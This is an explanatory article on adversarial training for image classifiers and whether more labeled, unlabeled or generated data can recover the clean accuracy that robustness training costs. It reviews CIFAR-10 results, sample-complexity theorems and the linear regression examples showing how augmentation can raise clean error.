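# Does more data restore the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training?

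## The accuracy gap and what closing it would mean

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A normally trained network can classify ordinary photographs almost without error and still fail on adversarial examples, which are copies whose pixel values someone has deliberately changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training includes these altered pictures in the training process. This removes much of the weakness, but the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about what causes the extra mistakes. If the cause is a shortage of training images, adding more images should eliminate those mistakes.

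### Attacks and the two accuracies

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. One percentage point of test accuracy therefore equals 100 images.

A test of robustness must limit how much an attacker can change an image, because unlimited changes could fool anyone. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. In its most common form (the ℓ∞ norm), the attacker may change every pixel value in the image, but none by more than ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Brightness in each color channel runs from 0 to 255, so each value may move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this budget for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Croce and colleagues explain that researchers chose such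 limits so that the true label of each image should stay the same. They also assume that the attacker knows the network completely, including its internal weights.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. Since making no change at all is one of the attacker's options, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, express the relation as a sum:

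$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

A classifier's decision boundary is where its answer switches from one class to another. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that a change within ε can push across this boundary.

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because checking every permitted change to each image is computationally infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% robust accuracy under a one-step attack,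 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make results comparable. It is now the standard test and the basis for the RobustBench rankings. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two follow the gradient of a loss and adjust their step size automatically, a third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

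Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of the models and about 3 points for the well-known methods. One model had a reported 92.8% clean accuracy and 66.9% robust accuracy, which would have looked close to solving the problem of lost clean accuracy, but the re-test measured its robust accuracy at only 26.9%.

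### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, as small as possible on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced this with a problem in two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change the attacker adds. The attack is the inner maximization, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and training is the outer minimization, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

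No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure starts from a random point within the budget around the image. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed further than ε from the original. In formula, with step size α and Π for the pulling back,

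$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack altered each training image in seven steps of size 2 (on the 0–255 scale), and the weights were then updated to lower the loss on the altered image. This was repeated throughout training, and the attack had to start afresh each time because the weights had changed.

The adversarial training objective has no separate term for clean images. The loss on a clean image cannot exceed the worst-case loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. But the objective does not reward extra accuracy on clean images if that accuracy makes the network easier to attack.

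TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, separates the two aims:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes any difference between the network's output on the clean image, f(x), and its output on the most damaging permitted alteration of that image, f(x′). Because the second term uses no label, unlabeled images can help to estimate it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The weight β (1/λ in their notation) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

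Their measurements give an idea of that rate. With β = 0.1, a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reached 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With β = 1 it reached 87.0% and 44.7%, and with β = 5 it reached 81.7% and 50.6%. The trade-off worsened as β increased. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only about 6.

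### A starting example

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares the main training methods at ε = 8/255. It uses WRN-28-10, a wide residual network that is common in this field, with 28 layers and ten times the width of the basic design. It measures robust accuracy with a PGD attack rather than AutoAttack, so those figures are probably a few points too high.

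| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard, with 500,000 extra unlabeled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |

The clean-accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of the normally trained model minus that of the adversarially trained one. Here it is 7.9 points for adversarial training and 11.2 points for TRADES. In terms of test images, the standard network gets about 480 of the 10,000 wrong, the adversarially trained one about 1,270 and the TRADES one about 1,600. (The figures for adversarial training are identical to those that Mądry and colleagues had published for a slightly different wide network, and may simply repeat them. Their network also reached 95.2% under standard training, so the gap of 7.9 points holds in either case.)

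Two other differences are easy to confuse with this gap. The first is between the clean and robust accuracy of a single model. In the table it is 41.5 points for adversarial training and 28.6 points for TRADES, so TRADES does better on this measure, although it has lost more clean accuracy. Much of the public discussion of robustness concerns a difference of this kind. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 100%, while the best robust accuracy barely exceeded 70%. An explanation for low robust accuracy need not also explain the loss of clean accuracy.

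The other gap is between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images. In a separate experiment with a smaller network and a budget of only 2/255, Raghunathan and colleagues reached almost 100% robust accuracy in training and 77.9% in testing, a gap of about 22 points. The same model's clean-accuracy gap was 1.9 points (92.7% against 94.6%). A large gap between training and testing is usually a sign that a model has too few examples, and more data may well shrink it. That would not show whether the lost clean accuracy also returns, which has to be measured directly.

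### When the gap counts as closed

The size of the gap depends on which standard model is used for comparison. Bunzel (2026) calculated the gap in *VanillaBench* for 186 robust models from RobustBench, using several reference models. For the 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the mean gap was 12.0 points against the best standard model on record, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, and 7.6 points against a standard network of the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust model, with 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, was still 5.9 points below the best standard model in clean accuracy.

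The larger averages include accuracy lost by using a weaker network, which is unrelated to robustness, so a comparison within one architecture is more informative about the effect of data. Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks lost clean accuracy under adversarial training and in some cases ended up predicting the same class for every image.

Extra data complicates the comparison further, because it also helps standard models. There are two reasonable yardsticks:

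- **A standard model trained on the original data.** A robust model that matches it has regained the clean accuracy that adversarial training took away. For someone who has extra images and wants a robust classifier without a loss against the old one, this may be enough.
- **A standard model given the same extra data.** A robust model that matches this one shows that, with those images, robustness no longer costs any clean accuracy. This is the stricter test.

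In the starting example, the first yardstick is 95.2% and the second is 96.4%. A robust model with 95.5% clean accuracy would exceed the first but fall 0.9 points short of the second. Published comparisons often mix the two. Bunzel's same-architecture reference for WRN-28-10 is the 96.0% from the original paper on that network, but many of the robust models on the leaderboard were trained with additional images. Croce and colleagues mark such entries because extra data gives an advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The same-architecture gap for these models is therefore likely to look smaller than it would with equal data.

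Clean accuracy can also rise without new data. Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 1 on a wide residual network, which raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 88.6% but cut robust accuracy from 56.6% to 49.1%. This trades robustness for clean accuracy and does not close the gap. Shrinking the perturbation budget has a similar effect because the network has less to withstand. In the small-network experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, the gap was 1.9 points at ε = 2/255 and 0.5 points at 1/255. Evidence that data closes the gap should therefore show clean accuracy rising without a drop in robust accuracy, with the same budget and attack before and after.

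### Kinds of added data and the two positions

Researchers have tried three sources of additional training images. The most direct source is more labeled images of the same kind, but these are expensive because people have to check the labels. Unlabeled images are cheaper. In robust self-training, the main method that uses them, an already trained model assigns pseudo-labels, and the robust model trains on these as if they were correct. The third source is a generative model, such as a diffusion model, that learns to produce new images resembling its training set. Computing power is the main limit on how many images it can produce. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

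Raghunathan and colleagues argue that clean accuracy falls because there is too little training data. They reason that if the permitted changes never alter the correct answer, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, and training should find it with enough examples. Another view is that part of the loss is inherent and would remain with unlimited data, because in some problems the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one. Zhang and colleagues construct an artificial problem where this is the case.

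## How many labeled and unlabeled examples robust learning needs

Raghunathan and colleagues trace the lost clean accuracy to a shortage of training data. Standard training reaches about 95% clean accuracy with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so their explanation works only if robust classifiers need more examples than ordinary ones. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can have a far larger sample complexity than standard learning, even on a very simple problem.

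### The two-Gaussian model

The problem replaces photographs with points in d dimensions, where d corresponds to the number of pixel values in an image. The points belong to two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1. A point x with label y has the form

$$x = y\,\mu + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here μ is a fixed vector unknown to the learner, g is random noise with an independent normal value in each coordinate, and σ is the size of the noise. The two classes are round clouds of points centered on μ and −μ. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Because σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal when d is large. One coordinate is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the weak evidence from all d coordinates adds up.

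A linear classifier combines this evidence using a vector of weights w. It multiplies each coordinate of x by the matching coordinate of w, adds the products, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. The ideal weights are μ itself. A learner can estimate them from n labeled examples by reversing the sign of every example from class −1 and taking the average:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

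Schmidt and colleagues prove three things about this model:

- **Clean accuracy needs one example.** If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), the classifier built from a single labeled point has, with high probability, a clean error of at most 1%.
- **About ε²√d examples are enough for robust accuracy.** With a constant multiple of that number, the same averaging rule has a robust error of at most 1%. This holds for budgets up to 1/4. For budgets below ¼·d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.
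- **No method can do with many fewer.** If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has an error of one half, because it is right about one of the two classes and an adversary cannot change its answer. The lower bound therefore means that no method can do noticeably better than this trivial classifier. The bound applies to neural networks as well as linear classifiers, even when the learner has unlimited computing power. The upper and lower bounds differ only by constants and a factor of log d.

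### Where the factor √d comes from

The proof of the upper bound compares how far the estimate separates the classes with how much an attacker can take away. After n examples, ŵ equals μ plus leftover noise of length about σ√(d/n). If we rescale ŵ to length 1 and apply it to a new example from class +1, the total (the "score") is on average about

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}$$

and it varies from example to example by about σ. With n = 1 the average score is roughly √d/σ. This exceeds the variation σ as long as σ is below d^(1/4), so one example is enough for good clean accuracy.

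The best attack shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of the matching weight. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise in that coordinate, but all d shifts push the score in the same direction and can lower it by up to ε√d. The classifier withstands the attack if its average score exceeds ε√d by a few multiples of σ. Dividing both sides by √d shows that √(n/(n+σ²)) must be somewhat larger than ε. Since σ² is on the order of √d, this requires n on the order of ε²√d.

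For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw μ at random from a normal distribution. Given n examples, μ still follows a normal distribution, now centered on a vector m that depends only on the examples. To the learner, new points from class +1 are therefore distributed around m, and new points from class −1 are distributed in the same way around −m. The attacker can also compute m, and can make the two distributions identical by subtracting m from every point in class +1 and adding it to every point in class −1. Any classifier is then wrong half the time.

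This attack is allowed if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. The coordinates of m have a typical size of √(n/(n+σ²)), the same quantity as in the upper bound. The largest of d such random values is about √(2 log d) times the typical one, which explains the extra log d. The attack applies the same shift to every point in a class, whatever the classifier, so the difficulty does not depend on the attacker tailoring each change.

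### Data that remove the extra need

The result depends strongly on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern with probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for good clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples (up to a log factor) to withstand perturbation budgets large enough to matter for them.

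A small non-linear step removes the need for extra examples. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 according to its sign, an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change its output, because no permitted change can flip a coordinate's sign. The robust error then equals the clean error, and one example is enough for both.

Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly nearly black or nearly white. They replaced the first layer of a small network with a fixed thresholding layer, and the network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a budget of 0.1 (with brightness scaled from 0 to 1), this change alone gave almost the best robustness known at the time. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colors take many intermediate values.

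A suitable architecture can sometimes substitute for additional data. Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons the Gaussian lower bound might not apply to photographs. The noise in real images could be much smaller than in the Gaussian model, or a method could use knowledge about the classes that does not come from the training examples.

### The evidence from images

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified the training images almost perfectly under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images, while its clean test accuracy was about 87%. They concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

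They also trained networks on random subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers) and attacked each network with several budgets. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough for the curves to level off, clean accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did.

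These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they provide little evidence about the clean-accuracy gap. For each subset and attack, Schmidt and colleagues kept the best result from all their networks. The best clean accuracy usually came from a network with standard training, and the best robust accuracy from one trained against the largest budget. The curves therefore compare different networks and don't show how a robust network's clean accuracy changes as its training set grows.

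### Why the extra examples need no labels

Robustness will often be too expensive if it needs many more labeled images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that in the two-Gaussian model the additional examples can all be unlabeled. They generalized the model slightly by setting σ = (n₀d)^(1/4), where n₀ is the number of labeled examples that gives a usable but mediocre clean accuracy. Robust learning then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times n₀ examples.

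Their method is self-training in two steps. The learner first averages the n₀ labeled examples into a rough classifier and uses it to assign pseudo-labels to ñ unlabeled points. It then applies the averaging rule again, this time to the pseudo-labeled points. With pseudo-labels ỹ, the final weights are

$$\hat w_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n} \tilde y_i x_i = \gamma\,\mu + \text{noise}$$

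where γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A correctly labeled point adds μ to the sum and a wrongly labeled one subtracts it. As long as the rough classifier is right more than half the time, γ is positive and the sum still points toward μ. The wrong labels make the signal shorter but do not reverse it, and the noise shrinks as ñ grows.

One complication in this argument is that errors in the pseudo-labels depend on the noise, because the rough classifier makes mistakes where the noise misleads it. To handle this, Carmon and colleagues separate the noise along the rough classifier's direction from the noise in the other d − 1 directions. Only the first part influences the pseudo-labels. The rest, which is nearly all of the noise in high dimensions, averages out as if the labels had been assigned at random.

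Unlabeled collections from the internet also contain pictures that belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues model these as pure noise and assume that only a fraction α of the unlabeled data is relevant. The total number of unlabeled points must then grow by a factor of 1/α². If half of them are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many points in total and twice as many relevant ones. If nine in ten are irrelevant, it needs a hundred times as many in total. For at least some choices of μ, self-training fails with substantially fewer points, so the increase is inherent to the method rather than an artifact of the proof. Filtering out irrelevant pictures before training can therefore greatly reduce the amount of unlabeled data needed.

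### A worked example

Suppose d = 10⁸, ε = 1/4 and n₀ = 1. Each coordinate then has a signal of about 1 and noise with standard deviation σ = 100. The ideal weights μ give an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. An attacker can lower this score by at most 2,500, so the ideal classifier is practically perfect with or without an attack.

A classifier built from one labeled example is much weaker. Its score averages only 100, with the same variation of 100, and an attacker can lower it by about 2,000, so it classifies most clean points correctly but almost none under attack.

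The theorems use the factor ε²√(d/n₀), which here is 625. Carmon and colleagues prove that 4 × 625 = 2,500 labeled examples, or one labeled example and 288 × 625 = 180,000 unlabeled ones, are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%. The lower bound rules out any useful robustness with 4 or fewer examples (625 / (8 log d)).

These guarantees are loose. Putting the numbers directly into the error formulas from the two proofs, and ignoring small random fluctuations, gives much narrower limits:

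| Question | From the theorems | From the error formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error with one label | at most 33% | about 16% |
| Number of labels with which every method still fails under attack | 4 | about 15 |
| Labels sufficient for 0.1% robust error | 2,500 | about 860 |
| Unlabeled examples sufficient when added to one label | 180,000 | about 1,840 |

The largest difference is in the last row. The proof of Carmon and colleagues relies only on γ being at least 1/6, and the number of unlabeled points needed grows with 1/γ², so this cautious assumption alone multiplies the requirement by 36. With 16% wrong pseudo-labels, γ is actually about 0.68. Replacing true labels with pseudo-labels then costs a factor of about 2, and not the factor of 72 that separates 2,500 from 180,000. (The theorems also require 625 to exceed a constant that Carmon and colleagues leave unspecified. The direct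 calculation avoids that condition.)

The dimension d in this example is deliberately very large, because the gap between clean and robust learning appears only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴, or 256 n₀ for ε = 1/4. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d is 3,072. The model would predict a gap at that size only if far fewer than 12 labeled images were enough to train a usable classifier, which is unrealistic. The model's ε is also measured relative to the distance between the classes, so it cannot be compared with 8/255. The theorem proves that a large gap is possible, and the experiments suggest that one exists for photographs, but we cannot use the formula to calculate how many more photographs a robust network needs.

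### How far the results extend beyond Gaussians

Several groups independently reached similar conclusions about labels at about the same time. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) proved almost the same theorem for the two-Gaussian model, with one label and on the order of ε²√d unlabeled points. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) used a learner that finds the direction in which the unlabeled points are most spread out, which is approximately the line through the two class centers. It then uses the one labeled point to decide which end is +1. This method uses no pseudo-labels, but its guarantee requires on the order of d unlabeled points, many more than self-training needs.

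Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, determined the best possible rate for labeled learning in this model. The robust error above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to d/n, times a factor that depends on how well the classes remain separated under attack. The result covers attack budgets measured in any ℓp norm, so the need for more data extends beyond attacks that limit the change in each coordinate.

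Zhai and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the distribution of the data. For any classifier from a given class, with high probability,

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{instability} + \text{clean training error} + \text{complexity term}$$

Instability is the share of inputs for which some permitted change to the input changes the classifier's prediction. Like the second term of TRADES, it can be measured without labels. The other two terms, which form the usual bound on clean error, require labels.

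Uesato and colleagues use the same kind of split to explain why unlabeled images should help on CIFAR-10. Of the 54 points of robust error in the network of Mądry and colleagues, 13 come from images it gets wrong even without an attack, and 41 from images it gets right until an attacker alters them. Unlabeled images can reduce the 41 points, but under this argument, reducing the other 13, which are the clean error, still requires labels. On its own, the argument is a reason to expect unlabeled images to raise robust accuracy, but no particular reason to expect them to raise clean accuracy. It also does not specify how many unlabeled images are needed.

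Unlabeled data cannot always replace labels. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) studies a stronger attacker who can shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount. Its bound on the resulting error holds only if the labeled share of the training set exceeds a minimum that depends on the data and the class of classifiers. Adjusting the method's parameters can lower this minimum but weakens the error guarantee. The paper also notes that unlabeled data are useless for classification without some assumption about how inputs relate to labels.

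A more general approach is to study what a given class of classifiers can learn in the worst case, with no assumption about the distribution. The standard measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Standard learning is possible exactly when this number is finite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning. However, the number of examples their method requires can be exponential in the VC dimension, and in some cases the learner must be "improper", meaning that it must be allowed to output a classifier from outside the class.

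Montasser and colleagues prove that this freedom can be necessary by building a class whose members all classify a set of unaltered points correctly. The members differ only in which permitted alterations of those points they misclassify. A learner can check for these errors around its training points, but not around points it has never seen. Montasser and colleagues extend this construction to a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper method can learn robustly from any number of examples, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for the data.

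Idealized adversarial training is a proper method because it selects the weights of a fixed architecture that have the lowest worst-case loss on the training set. It would fail in constructed cases like this one however much data it had. It is unknown whether anything similar happens with real networks and photographs, but the result shows that more data is not always sufficient without a suitable learning rule.

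In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) showed that robust learning can need far fewer labels than examples. They use a stricter version of the VC dimension, which counts how many points the class can label in every way while keeping each label constant across all permitted changes to the point. This dimension can be far smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of labels needed depends only on the stricter dimension, up to log factors. The learner also needs about as many unlabeled examples as a fully supervised method would need labeled ones. For any k, there is a case where a supervised method needs at least on the order of k labels, while the new method needs a constant number of labels and on the order of k unlabeled examples.

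The method resembles robust self-training. The learner uses the labels to find a classifier with low clean error, uses it to label the remaining examples, and then runs a robust learning method on the result. The main difference is in the first step, which counts a classifier as wrong on a point if any permitted alteration of that point changes its answer. This rules out many candidates early, which is why so few labels are enough.

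The saving in labels depends on whether the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. If the best available classifier has a robust error of η, Attias and colleagues guarantee only an error of about 3η with the small number of labels, so a best possible error of 10% could become 30%. Getting arbitrarily close to η takes about as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the distribution of the unlabeled inputs exactly. No current CIFAR-10 classifier is close to perfectly robust at 8/255, so it is uncertain whether a perfectly robust one exists for the practical problem.

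*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews later work that clarifies when robust learning needs more data. For linear classifiers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the extra data needed grows in proportion to the dimension when the attacker's budget is similar to the distance between the classes, and that no extra data is needed when the budget is much smaller. For simple logical rules on strings of d bits, Gourdeau and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows polynomially with d if the attacker may flip fewer than about log d bits, and faster than any polynomial if the attacker may flip more.

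Cullina and colleagues, whose work is also covered in the survey by Xiong and colleagues, proved that linear classifiers have the same VC dimension with and without an attacker, so the worst-case upper bounds on the number of examples needed are the same. This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues because a worst-case bound covers the hardest distributions, on which even ordinary learning needs many examples. In the two-Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs unusually few examples, but robust learning does not.

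### What the theorems leave open about clean accuracy

All the lower bounds above concern robust error and do not imply that a robust classifier will make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. In the two-Gaussian model, the classifier with weights μ has the best clean accuracy and is also highly robust. Carmon and colleagues note that clean and robust accuracy "align" in this model, because a better estimate of μ generally improves both.

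In the worked example, averaging ten labeled examples gives about 99.9% clean accuracy but practically no robust accuracy. Averaging 860 makes the classifier robust, but clean accuracy had almost no room to improve. Similarly, every classifier in the construction of Montasser and colleagues is right on all the ordinary points, and only robustness is hard to learn.

Attias and colleagues have one result about clean error, in which robustness helps clean accuracy instead of reducing it. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, a learner can use this fact to reach low clean error with fewer labels, in some cases even when the ordinary VC dimension is infinite. But this requires an improper method designed for the purpose, and the result does not apply to adversarial training as practiced.

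A shortage of data can therefore explain the lost clean accuracy only if there is also a reason why training for robustness on too few examples would produce a classifier that is less accurate on ordinary images than standard training would on the same data.

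## The case that lost clean accuracy is a small-sample effect

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a simple learning problem in which adversarial training loses clean accuracy only because there are too few examples. A year later, Raghunathan and colleagues worked out general conditions for this loss and proved that unlabeled data can remove it in linear regression.

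Raghunathan and colleagues needed a problem that excluded two other explanations for the lost clean accuracy. First, a network may be too simple to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This seems unlikely on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network classified 100% of the training images correctly with and without an attack. Second, the training procedure may get stuck in a poor solution, so they used a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global one.

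### Why the gap should vanish with unlimited data

The argument assumes label-preserving perturbations, which are alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Let f* be the predictor with the lowest possible clean loss. If f* gives the same answer before and after every permitted perturbation, its robust loss equals its clean loss. Any other predictor has a robust loss at least as high as its clean loss, which is at least as high as the clean loss of f*. So f* also has the lowest possible robust loss.

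With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent f*, standard and adversarial training both learn f*. For classification, this requires the most probable class to stay the same under attack, but its probability may change.

### Choosing among models that fit the data

The 2020 paper studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d inputs. The true value is y = xᵀθ*, without noise, and the learner has to find the parameters θ*. With fewer training examples than inputs, infinitely many choices of θ fit the examples exactly. Large neural networks can likewise fit their training data perfectly in many ways.

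Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training picks the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. Gradient descent does the same in linear regression if it starts from zero. They compare two models:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{std}}:\quad \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } X\theta = y$$

$$\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}:\quad \text{the shortest } \theta \text{ with } X\theta = y \text{ and } X'\theta = y'$$

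The standard model fits only the original examples, with inputs X and values y. The augmented model, which stands in for adversarial training, also fits perturbed copies X′ of them, all with correct values y′. The clean error is the average squared difference from the true value on new, unaltered inputs:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta^*), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

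The matrix Σ describes how much real inputs vary in each direction. A mistake in a parameter affects predictions much more when the matching input varies widely than when it is nearly always zero.

A small example shows how the copies can do harm even though they add correct information and rule out wrong models.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the true parameters are θ* = (1, 0, 1). The inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10. The only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), and its true value is 1.

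This example fixes the third parameter at 1 and leaves the first two undetermined. The shortest solution sets both to zero, so the standard model is (0, 0, 1). It is wrong only in the first parameter, so its clean error is 1² × 1 = 1.

The perturbed copy is (1, 1, 0). Its true value is also 1, so the perturbation preserves the label. To fit it, the first two parameters must add up to 1. The shortest way to do this is to split the total equally, which gives (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first parameter, but the second parameter, which was correct, is now off by ½. Because the second input varies much more than the first, the clean error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 10 = 2.75.

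Fitting the copy fixes only the sum of two parameters, and the preference for short solutions determines how that sum is split between them. In this example, fitting the copy raises clean error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. With equal variances, it lowers clean error from 1 to ½.

### When perturbed copies raise clean error

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper generalizes this calculation. It splits the part of θ* that the standard model misses into two pieces. The piece v is what the copies reveal, and w is what remains unknown after fitting them. The standard model's mistake is v + w and the augmented model's is w, so the difference in clean error is

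$$\text{standard model's error} - \text{augmented model's error} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,v^\top\Sigma w$$

The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second term can be negative because the standard model's mistakes in v and w may partly cancel on real inputs, and correcting only v removes this cancellation. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). The first term is 2.75 and the second term is −4.5, so the clean error rises by 1.75.

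Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions, each of which guarantees that the copies do no harm:

- **All directions vary equally.** If Σ is the identity matrix, the second term is zero, because v and w are at right angles.
- **The data cover every direction.** If the examples and their copies together span the whole space, nothing remains unknown and w is zero.
- **A single copy adds information along one principal axis of the inputs.** The copy (1, 1, 0) fails this condition because it mixes two axes with different variances.

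The second condition makes the effect depend on sample size. With enough independent examples, even the standard model recovers θ* exactly, and the gap disappears. Fitting perturbed copies can hurt clean accuracy only when there are too few examples to determine the parameters.

The cause is a mismatch between the solutions that training favors and the directions that matter on real inputs, and it can occur even when the learner doesn't minimize Euclidean length. Raghunathan and colleagues give a second example in which the learner minimizes the sum of the absolute parameter values, which favors models that use few input coordinates. Take three possible inputs, (1.5, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (1.5, 0, 1), all with the true value 2.5. If the training set contains only the first, the learned parameters are (5/3, 0, 0), which also give the correct value for the third. If the learner must also fit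 the second input as a perturbed copy, the parameters become (0, 2.5, 0), which predict 0 for the third. Clean error therefore rises when the third input is more common than the second.

### The staircase

The two papers also give a more visual example. The input is a position t on a line, and the true value is t rounded down, so the true function looks like a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers i, and a few lie slightly to the right, at i + ε. An attacker may move an input between i and i + ε, which never changes the true value.

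The learner fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes through the training points with the least bending. If those points are all whole numbers, the spline is a straight line. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and slightly wrong at the rare shifted points. If the learner must also fit the shifted copies, the curve has to flatten at every step. That curve is accurate near the training points but extrapolates badly.

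For example, suppose there are ten stairs, numbered 0 to 9, and the training set contains only stairs 0 to 4. The straight line correctly predicts 9 at position 9. If the copies fill the whole interval from i to i + ε, the fitted curve stays level from position 4 onward, so it predicts 4 at position 9.

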